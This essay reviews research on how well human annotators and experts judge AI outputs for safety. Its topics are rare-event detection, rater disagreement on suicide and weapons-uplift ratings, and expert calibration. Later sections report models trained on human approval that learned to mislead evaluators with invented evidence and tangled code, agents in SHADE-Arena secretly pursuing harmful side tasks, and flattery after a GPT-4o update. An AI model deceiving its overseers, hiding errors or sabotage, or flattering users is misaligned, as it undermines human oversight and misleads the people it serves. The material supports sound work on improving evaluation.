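Correcting the crowd's probabilities with a formula fixes this. Among images the crowd had given a roughly 29% to 43% chance of being blasts, about 75% were blasts. The formula moved many of them above 50%. It kept the crowd's ranking of the images the same, so it worked much like lowering the cutoff. The crowd's answers already contained most of the information needed to find the blasts, but the 50% cutoff discarded it.

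The comparison between formats is not entirely fair to yes-or-no labels, because Epping and colleagues did not correct the votes by lowering the cutoff. A company could do this, for example by flagging any item that three of nine annotators call dangerous. They also did not correct the crowd's original probabilities without first correcting individuals' probabilities, so it is unclear how much that first step contributed.

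Finally, the researchers trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images held back from training. The classifiers largely reproduced the annotators' errors. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, classifiers trained on the majority's yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Those trained on the crowd-corrected probabilities missed the fewest. However, every classifier's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels, so they still need to be checked even after the labels are corrected.

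A base rate of 20% is high for AI safety. If only one transcript in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 300 false alarms for every dangerous transcript. Correction also needs test items whose true answers are known, including enough dangerous ones. If an annotator judged 200 items, and a third were test items split evenly between dangerous and safe, the annotator would see about 33 known dangerous cases. A developer may not have that many for some kinds of behavior.

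### Probe items, second readers and rewards

Developers could also plant extra dangerous cases, called probe items, in the ordinary work. Airports already do this by projecting images of guns and explosives into scans of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by asking people to find the letter T among Ls. They mixed 50 probes, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. With the probes, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms did not rise.

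When people searched for both T and O but the probes contained only one of the letters, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that probes drew people's gaze toward shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes. Probes also helped without feedback, which suggests they work mainly by making a target seem more common. Planting transcripts with malicious code might therefore help annotators find malicious code but not deception. Becker and colleagues think varied probes might improve detection across a broad category such as weapons, but they did not test this.

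It is uncertain whether probes improve sensitivity or only lower the criterion. In the letter task, false alarms were so rare that the researchers couldn't measure the two separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found that probes mostly lowered the criterion. The study compared two methods that took the same amount of work. In one, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person judged each image, and the time saved went to extra images with targets, which raised the base rate from 4% to 44%. The extra images increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, so Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics. They tested only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, so they could easily have missed a moderate gain.

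Having a second person judge every case has a mixed record. If two annotators each miss 40% of dangerous cases, and their misses are independent, only 16% of dangerous cases get past both. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which the second reader tended to miss the same targets as the first. Becker and colleagues describe one study in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

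Some researchers have tried to change people's motivation. Kunar and colleagues describe experiments in which paying people for correct answers and penalizing misses, or paying more for rare targets, reduced the effect. In their own experiments, untrained participants looked for cancers in mammograms at a base rate of 4%. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. When participants were falsely told they were doing badly on both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not clearly fall. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms, though it helped in a letter task. Reading about the medical importance of the work reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms, but there were only 20 people in each group.

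Companies can also choose their annotators. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The best predictor was how well the same person found common targets. This helps with screening, because a test with many dangerous examples needs far fewer items than one with a realistic base rate.

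Changing the question may remove the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect disappeared, presumably because people no longer had to decide how much evidence was enough. But with this method, people pick something from every display, including the many with no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned. Asking annotators to choose the most suspicious of 20 transcripts might likewise help them find candidates, but someone would still have to decide which candidates are dangerous.

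### From images to transcripts

Almost all of these experiments used images that people can judge in seconds. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) also found the prevalence effect in identity checks, where people had to notice that a face did not match the photo on an ID. But reading a transcript requires understanding what a model did and why, so the finding that sensitivity stays constant may not carry over to it. An annotator who skims because they expect to find nothing will overlook evidence that a careful reader would see, and lowering their criterion for flagging transcripts afterwards can't recover it. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that no target was present when targets were common, but 13.5 seconds when they were rare.

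The base rates differ too. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, and few studies have gone below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly in proportion to the difference between the two base rates. If that pattern holds, going from 1% to 0.01% would add little, because the difference is less than one percentage point. But the formula that minimizes mistakes would raise the criterion much further, and we can't tell from the available studies which prediction is closer to what people do.

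Testing this directly on transcripts would take a lot of reading. Researchers would need 5,000 transcripts to measure miss rates on 50 dangerous ones at a base rate of 1%, which is more than 800 hours of reading at ten minutes per transcript. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need 500,000 transcripts. A smaller first experiment could give different groups of annotators the same 50 dangerous transcripts at base rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, with and without feedback. Half of each group would assign labels and the other half would estimate probabilities.

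## Whether experts agree about severe harm

Developers often ask experts to judge responses about suicide or weapons, usually with ratings on a scale because such harms vary in severity and likelihood. In 2026, three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses barely agreed with one another, while three specialists in chemical and biological safety agreed closely. The difference probably comes more from the items each group rated and the questions they were asked than from their professions.

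### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, wrote to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. A 5 was always the best score, so on the two harm factors it meant no harm.

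| Factor | ICC | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
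| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, a common cutoff for poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about responses on ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists and traced the differences to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B asked whether the user would stay in the conversation and seek help. Psychiatrist C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, so more training would not remove the disagreement, and averaging would only hide it.

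### How much of the disagreement is principled

The best evidence for their view comes from the factor on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two psychiatrists seem to have applied different rules, each with some consistency.

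The rubric allowed both. A 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. A response that recommended seeing a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fit neither description. Asking whether the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, and separately whether it recommended seeing a doctor, would probably have produced much higher agreement. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but a company could settle that with a single policy instead of having them decide it 360 times.

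Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. A constant difference in strictness between raters can make alpha negative, but Jafari and colleagues interpret the value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. If one person rates every response 4 and another rates every response 2, alpha is about −1, even though neither person's ratings vary. The small positive ICC shows that the psychiatrists' ratings tended weakly to rise and fall together.

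The case for principled disagreement is much weaker for harm. The researchers describe C as the psychiatrist who saw the most potential harm, and cite C's high averages for severity and likelihood. On their rubric, however, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C saw the least harm. C might have read the scale backwards, but would then have considered death or irreversible harm likely for most of the responses. C may still have had a consistent outlook, different from the one the researchers describe, in which most responses were harmless but poor.

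The harm ratings also bunch near the safe end of the scale, and the ICC can be low for such ratings despite very good agreement, as *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) notes. For severity, real differences between responses account for 18.6% of the variance in ratings. If the true severities had been spread three times as widely, and the psychiatrists' errors had stayed the same size, the ICC would have been

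9 × 0.186 / (9 × 0.186 + 0.814) ≈ 0.67

The study therefore can't show how well these psychiatrists would agree on a mixture of harmless and dangerous responses.

The disagreements were modest in scale points. The researchers measured how far, on average, the three ratings were from their mean. Across risk categories, this distance ranged from 0.46 points for ADHD to 0.60 for hallucinations and suicide. For comparison, the distance is 0.44 for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. The gap between suicide and ADHD was only 0.14 points, averaged over all eight factors. It was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers had ten categories to choose from, and the highest and lowest of ten will differ somewhat by chance. Still, seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, so experts may well disagree more about suicide than about ADHD.

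The experts' ratings of severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, and Jafari and colleagues infer from this that the experts relied on an overall impression of risk. Part of the correlation comes from the rubric, which gives a response with no harmful content a 5 on both factors. To test whether experts can tell a severe but unlikely harm from a mild but likely one, researchers would need enough responses of each kind.

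The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits. Nobody rated the same response twice, so each psychiatrist's own consistency is unknown. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can often find good reasons for a score they have already given. A stronger test would include several psychiatrists with each outlook, have them state it beforehand, and check whether those who share an outlook agree more. Jafari and colleagues also recommend stating outlooks in advance and replicating the study with other panels.

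### Other panels of clinicians

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk under other conditions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77, and the three were unanimous on 74.7% of the 450 ratings. The rating form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and the most severe item determined the rating.

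Some of this agreement may have come from how the study was set up. All six clinicians on the panel worked for one company, trained for the task and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The form also marked all five aspects "not relevant" if a clinician saw no sign of risk, so agreement on that one judgment could count five times.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found low agreement (ICC 0.31) among 27 clinicians who rated how concerning chatbot replies were. Simulated users had tried to provoke harmful replies from nine chatbots, some much safer than others, so a lack of variety in the replies is a less likely explanation for the low agreement here. However, "concerning" is a broad term, and the clinicians may have had different concerns in mind.

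### Experts who agree on the order but not the level

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored the models' resistance in 50 conversations where an automated attacker pressed for dangerous information, and the harmfulness of 50 answers. Each score was the sum of four sub-scores, each from 0 to 25, and the experts did not know which model they were judging. The ICC was 0.912 for resistance and 0.853 for harmfulness.

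Yet the experts' average scores were quite different:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance (higher is safer) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| Harm (higher is more dangerous) | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 |

Jin and colleagues call one expert consistently stricter, but this expert seems to have given low scores in general rather than been especially worried about danger. A low score for resistance means more danger, while a low score for harm means less. The expert also scored in steps of five and never gave the highest marks for harm. When the researchers stretched the expert's harm scores to fill the scale, the ICC rose to 0.907.

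The ICC can be high despite an 11-point difference in the experts' averages because the conversations varied widely. For both figures to be correct, the true resistance scores must have had a standard deviation of at least about 20 points. The experts' scores are therefore useful for ranking conversations but less useful for applying a cutoff. If a company required a resistance score of 60, a typical conversation would pass with two of the experts and fail with the third.

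Several differences could explain why this panel agreed much more than the psychiatrists did. Its items ranged from firm refusals to detailed technical procedures, whereas most of the psychiatrists' items were fairly safe. Its questions were also more factual. An expert can check in the text whether a model held firm or supplied the missing steps, but not whether a chatbot ought to remind people that it is an AI. The panel's score also adds four sub-scores, which averages out some error, while the psychiatrists' ICCs are for single factors.

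The rubric probably affects agreement too, though a detailed one isn't enough to ensure it. Jin and colleagues tied their scores to descriptions, such as 10 for textbook-level content and 25 for operational content. Jafari and colleagues also described every point on their scales. No study has varied these features one at a time. Researchers could start by asking one panel to rate two sets of outputs, one ranging from harmless to dangerous and the other made up of similar cases.

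The chemical and biological experts agreed least on "innovation", which is how far an answer goes beyond publicly documented knowledge. Two of them gave average scores of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, and the third gave 9.8. Scoring innovation takes complete knowledge of what is already public, which nobody has. Innovation may also be the most important of the four sub-scores for a safety decision, since an answer that only repeats a textbook adds little danger.

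The experts judged only whether procedures looked usable. People with similar training may share mistaken beliefs about what would work, so a high ICC doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

### Likelihoods that nobody can check

Amazon's study of weapons uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone planning an attack, gave experts a harder task (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In a controlled exercise, 527 people without expert knowledge wrote plans concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased AI model, another had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and later revised it with the model's help.

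The 67 experts who rated the plans did not know which ones involved the model. Technical experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and the likelihood of success from 0 to 100%. Operational experts, with backgrounds such as terrorism research or law enforcement, estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot. Both groups also estimated how likely the whole plan was to cause mass casualties, except in the nuclear exercise.

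Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a likelihood scale, the researchers brought in another expert. They then averaged all the ratings.

The model counted as providing material uplift only if it improved some rating by at least 10% of its scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones, and both improvements were statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second test.

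This comparison between groups is the more reliable part of the study. An expert who overestimates every plan by ten points makes the same error in both groups, so it cancels out, as leniency does in a preference comparison. Compression of an expert's personal scale doesn't cancel out, so if experts rate true improvements of 20 points as only 8, the model falls short of the standard.

The study also compared the likelihoods themselves with fixed thresholds, and here the experts' differences matter more. These are the average estimates that a plan written with the model's help would cause mass casualties:

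| Domain | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 21% | 21% | 2% |

Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two groups' averages with the 4% threshold. For biological plans, the lower average was 2.6%, but the mean of the two groups was 11.1%, almost three times the threshold. Using the lower average did not change the overall conclusion about biological weapons, because the model also fell short on other criteria, but it could decide a closer case.

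The instructions asked both groups to assess the whole plan. If the experts followed them, the two figures are competing estimates of the same probability, and using the lower one means siding with the group that thought success less likely. The lower figure would make sense as an upper limit if the technical experts had considered only scientific obstacles and the operational experts only practical ones. A plan would then have to overcome both, so its chance of success couldn't exceed the lower estimate. If the obstacles were also independent, the chance would be about 0.5% (2.6% × 19.6%).

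Nobody can find out which group was more accurate, because that would require letting people carry out these plans and counting the outcomes. Gupta and colleagues call the ratings "projective" and describe this limitation as inherent to such research.

The thresholds, which the researchers took from records of past plots, are also uncertain. None of the 89 biological plots in those records caused 100 or more casualties, the goal set in the exercise, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten. Four out of 89 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

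Averaging can also hide the most dangerous plans. Suppose 97 of 100 plans have no chance of success and the other three each have an 80% chance. The average is 2.4%, below the biological threshold, even though three people have written plans that would probably work. The average reasonably estimates how often a typical user would succeed, but a safety team may care more about those three plans.

The rule for bringing in another expert works poorly at low probabilities. Estimates of 2% and 25% don't trigger it, although the second is more than twelve times the first and they are on opposite sides of the threshold. A rule based on ratios would catch them. Gupta and colleagues don't report an agreement statistic or how often extra experts were needed, so the size of the problem is unknown.

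### Tags and scores for Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 prompts about biology. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Experts had also given some prompts a kind of binary label, "Definitely Should Not Respond".

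Nova Premier answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 with that tag. The paper reports those 44 as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that about 72 prompts had the tag. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where 10 is the most dangerous.

The tags make the model look much worse than the average risk score does. One reason is that a tag describes the request, while a score describes the answer, and an answer to a dangerous request can be too vague to help. Another is that the average includes 34 answers to prompts without the tag. If those had all scored 0, the other 44 would have averaged about 7.4. We can't tell from the published average whether the answers were all moderately risky or a mixture of harmless and very dangerous ones. Krishna and colleagues also give no agreement statistic, so we don't know how many of the 44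 tags another panel would have assigned.

Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon judged the model safe to release.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In structured expert judgment, risk analysts decide how much to trust each expert by including "seed questions", whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't, among the questions of interest. The best-known version is Cooke's Classical Model. As Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, experts usually give three numbers for each quantity. They should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.

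The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values in them. The model measures the departure from this pattern with

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the observed share in each range, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.

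If one expert's counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3, T is about 6.1 and the calibration score is about 0.10. A more overconfident expert, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, has a T of about 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001. To weight each expert, the model multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow, informative ranges. If the two experts are equally informative, the first gets more than 700 times as much weight as the second. The model can also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

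Many experts do badly on such tests. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) randomly scrambled the panels in 49 studies and found that chance could not produce the variation in performance seen in the original panels. If some experts really are better, giving everyone's judgments equal weight wastes information.

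Whether the model's weights improve answers to new questions is less certain. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but these comparisons used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. True tests on other questions are rarely possible. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that some comparisons scored the results with the model's own formula, which may have favored the model.

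Calleo describes two further criticisms. The calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so honest estimates may not earn an expert the best expected score, and the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst picks. Calleo's own work concerns questions whose answers are related. If ten questions concern the same region, one surprise may cause an expert to miss all ten. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

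Seed questions also provide less information when they are related. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the model probably needs more than ten, so these studies were close to the minimum. More questions would help, but they would take more of the experts' time.

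For weapons uplift, seed questions could be about how many novices completed a harmless procedure in a laboratory trial. If both groups in Amazon's biological ratings were estimating the same probability, at least one was far off, and seed questions could reveal errors that large. Among 20 comparable events, about four should happen if 19.6% is right, and probably none or one if 2.6% is right. But telling 2.6% reliably from the 4% threshold would take more than 1,000 events. An expert who is well calibrated about laboratory work may still be badly calibrated about mass-casualty attacks, for which there are almost no past cases to use as seed questions.

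The method can't settle the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers, because there is no known answer to score them against. It could help with their harm ratings if researchers found cases with known outcomes. Such cases would be hard to collect, because the harm from a bad response may appear only months later, and the psychiatrists saw just one message and one reply.

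## Judging outputs that people cannot easily check

Researchers can test annotators of AI outputs on tasks whose correct answers are known but hidden from the annotators, much as they use seed questions to test experts. These experiments measure accuracy, not just agreement. People have done poorly in most of them, and in one they did much worse after a model had learned from human approval.

### Before and after training on approval

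*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear result of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually using a reward model. The researchers trained two small models this way and had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Untimed readers had already established the correct answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all of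 the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and a general one trained on users' choices between pairs of chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

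| | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. After the task-specific training, the annotators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The annotators tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

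The trained model's mistakes were harder to see. It invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing. Its programs were more tangled, so annotators relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test its annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its error was easy to find because the code was clearly structured.

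### A flaw in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems with the reading task, based on an inspection of the code. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only part of the passage, and GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from that part. Under these conditions, the model could learn to be persuasive but not to be correct. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, to reflect how people evaluate outputs, but their paper doesn't mention this. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

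Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the training for the task-specific reward or the programs.

The critique does not affect the finding that people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, at least for the reading task. A further experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the choice of reward matters a great deal. When they rewarded the model for being correct instead of for approval, its outputs were correct more often, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

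### Why the remaining errors are harder to catch

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, half of them wrong. Of the 500 wrong outputs, 400 contain an obvious error, which annotators catch 90% of the time, and 100 contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. They accept every correct output. A developer trains the model on the annotators' approval until only 40 outputs contain obvious errors. The other 360 may become correct, if the model can learn the task, or their errors may become subtle.

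| | Before training | After, if the model learns the task | After, if it learns to hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 500 | 860 | 500 |
| Obvious errors | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 100 | 460 |
| Outputs accepted | 63% | 95% | 92% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 26% | 67% | 84% |

The annotators are as skilled as before, but they now miss most of the errors because training has removed the ones they notice. A developer who tested them before training would expect them to catch 74% of wrong outputs. After training, they catch 33% in the better case, where the model is wrong 14% of the time, and 16% in the worse case, where it is wrong 50% of the time. The approval rate is nearly the same in both cases.

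Wen and colleagues' results resemble the last column. Correctness hardly changed, and they measured the rise in accepted errors on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues moved toward the middle column. Nobody measured whether people would catch a smaller share of that model's remaining errors, but the example suggests that this could happen even when training goes well.

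Similarly, if annotators reject only the sabotage they can see, testing them on the old model's sabotage will overstate how well they recognize the new model's.

Later work supports parts of this account but does not repeat the human study. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) deliberately trained a model to write convincing solutions with subtle mistakes. As training continued, the mistakes were confined to smaller parts of the solution, and people with limited time found them harder to spot. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common. The study did not measure whether people noticed. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has made deployed products misleading.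 The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a well-known case of training for approval going wrong.

### People, AI and combinations of the two

An AI model might help people catch errors they miss on their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 items from nine datasets, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reasoning puzzles, long stories and deception by AI assistants. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were 420 paid online workers without special expertise. They could search the internet and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on those tools.

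After setting aside one dataset that was too easy for the AI, the researchers compared results on 952 test items. The majority answer of three people was right on 49.9% of them, and the AI was right on 68.9%. Using people's answers only where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four items that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

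The deception items are closest to safety work. People read a transcript and judged whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious. Across the three deception datasets, the majority was right about 66% of the time. About 66% of the transcripts were deceptive, so always answering "yes" would have done just as well. People did worst on SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out a legitimate task while pursuing a harmful one on the side. They were right on 42% of those transcripts, and the AI judging them was right on 58%. Always answering "yes" would have been right on two-thirds.

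Some of these errors may come from the answer key. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as harmless if the agent did not complete its harmful task. An annotator who noticed a failed sabotage attempt and called the transcript suspicious would have been marked wrong. The researchers also removed the agents' written reasoning because it made deception too easy to detect.

People and the AI often caught different things in SHADE-Arena. People recognized familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI noticed details such as wrong payment amounts. They disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, which implies that someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 80% of the time. But the AI was as confident when it was wrong about deception as when it was right, so one couldn't use its confidence to decide when to ask a person.

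Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on items where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. In the other, the AI split each question into subtasks, asked people about the ones it was unsure of, and put together a final answer. These are the numbers of correct majority answers on the 122 test items:

| Items | AI alone | People alone | People shown two AI answers | People given subtasks |
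|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding (20) | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (16) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions (11) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception (17) | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All (122) | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

People who saw the AI's answers scored just one item higher than the AI alone. Individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because of a 17.4-percentage-point gain on items the AI got right. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time. The researchers call this overreliance. The suggestions don't seem to have made people less accurate on the items the AI got wrong, but they didn't reliably help there either, and those are the items for which oversight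 needs people.

Splitting the task into subtasks worked better than using the AI alone on fact-finding, where a person can look up each fact separately. It failed completely on deception because the AI split up the wrong question. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This failure is therefore weak evidence about people's judgment, since nobody asked them to judge the deception. The improvement on long stories wasn't due to people, because the AI answered nearly all of those subtasks itself.

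### Time limits and expertise

One objection is that these experiments gave amateurs difficult work and too little time. The passages in the reading task ran to about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Participants had three minutes, which was only enough to search for a relevant paragraph. They would surely have made fewer mistakes with more time, since the correct answers came from people without a time limit.

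But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. It may have made the increase larger, and Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits or more skilled annotators. They did remove the weakest candidates beforehand, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. Three minutes is also longer than annotators spend on some real tasks. Students spent a median of 57 seconds on each WildGuardMix prompt.

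Experts also make many mistakes when checking such outputs. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the relevant field and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and had planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to earn full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly.

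The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI systems in turn, each stronger than the last, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the AI was right on about 73% of the claims and the specialists reached 80.4% with its help, better than either alone. When a specialist had been right and the AI was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer in about five cases out of six. When both had been wrong, the specialist never found the right answer. No comparison group reviewed the same claims again without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from the repeated review itself.

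More time therefore helps, but checking a single claim of this kind can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of them, so reviewers are short of time in practice, not just in the experiments.

Experts also don't reliably recognize errors that they could check on the spot. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated how much they agreed with an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only changes that a viewer could recognize as wrong from the video. The raters had already watched and scored every video, and the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. Even so, they agreed less with a false score than with a correct one only about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

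Help that saves time can make people's judgments less reliable. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. They worked faster with relevant excerpts or AI-written explanations than with the full document, but the explanations led them to accept more wrong answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their specialty, and that people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop reading them closely.

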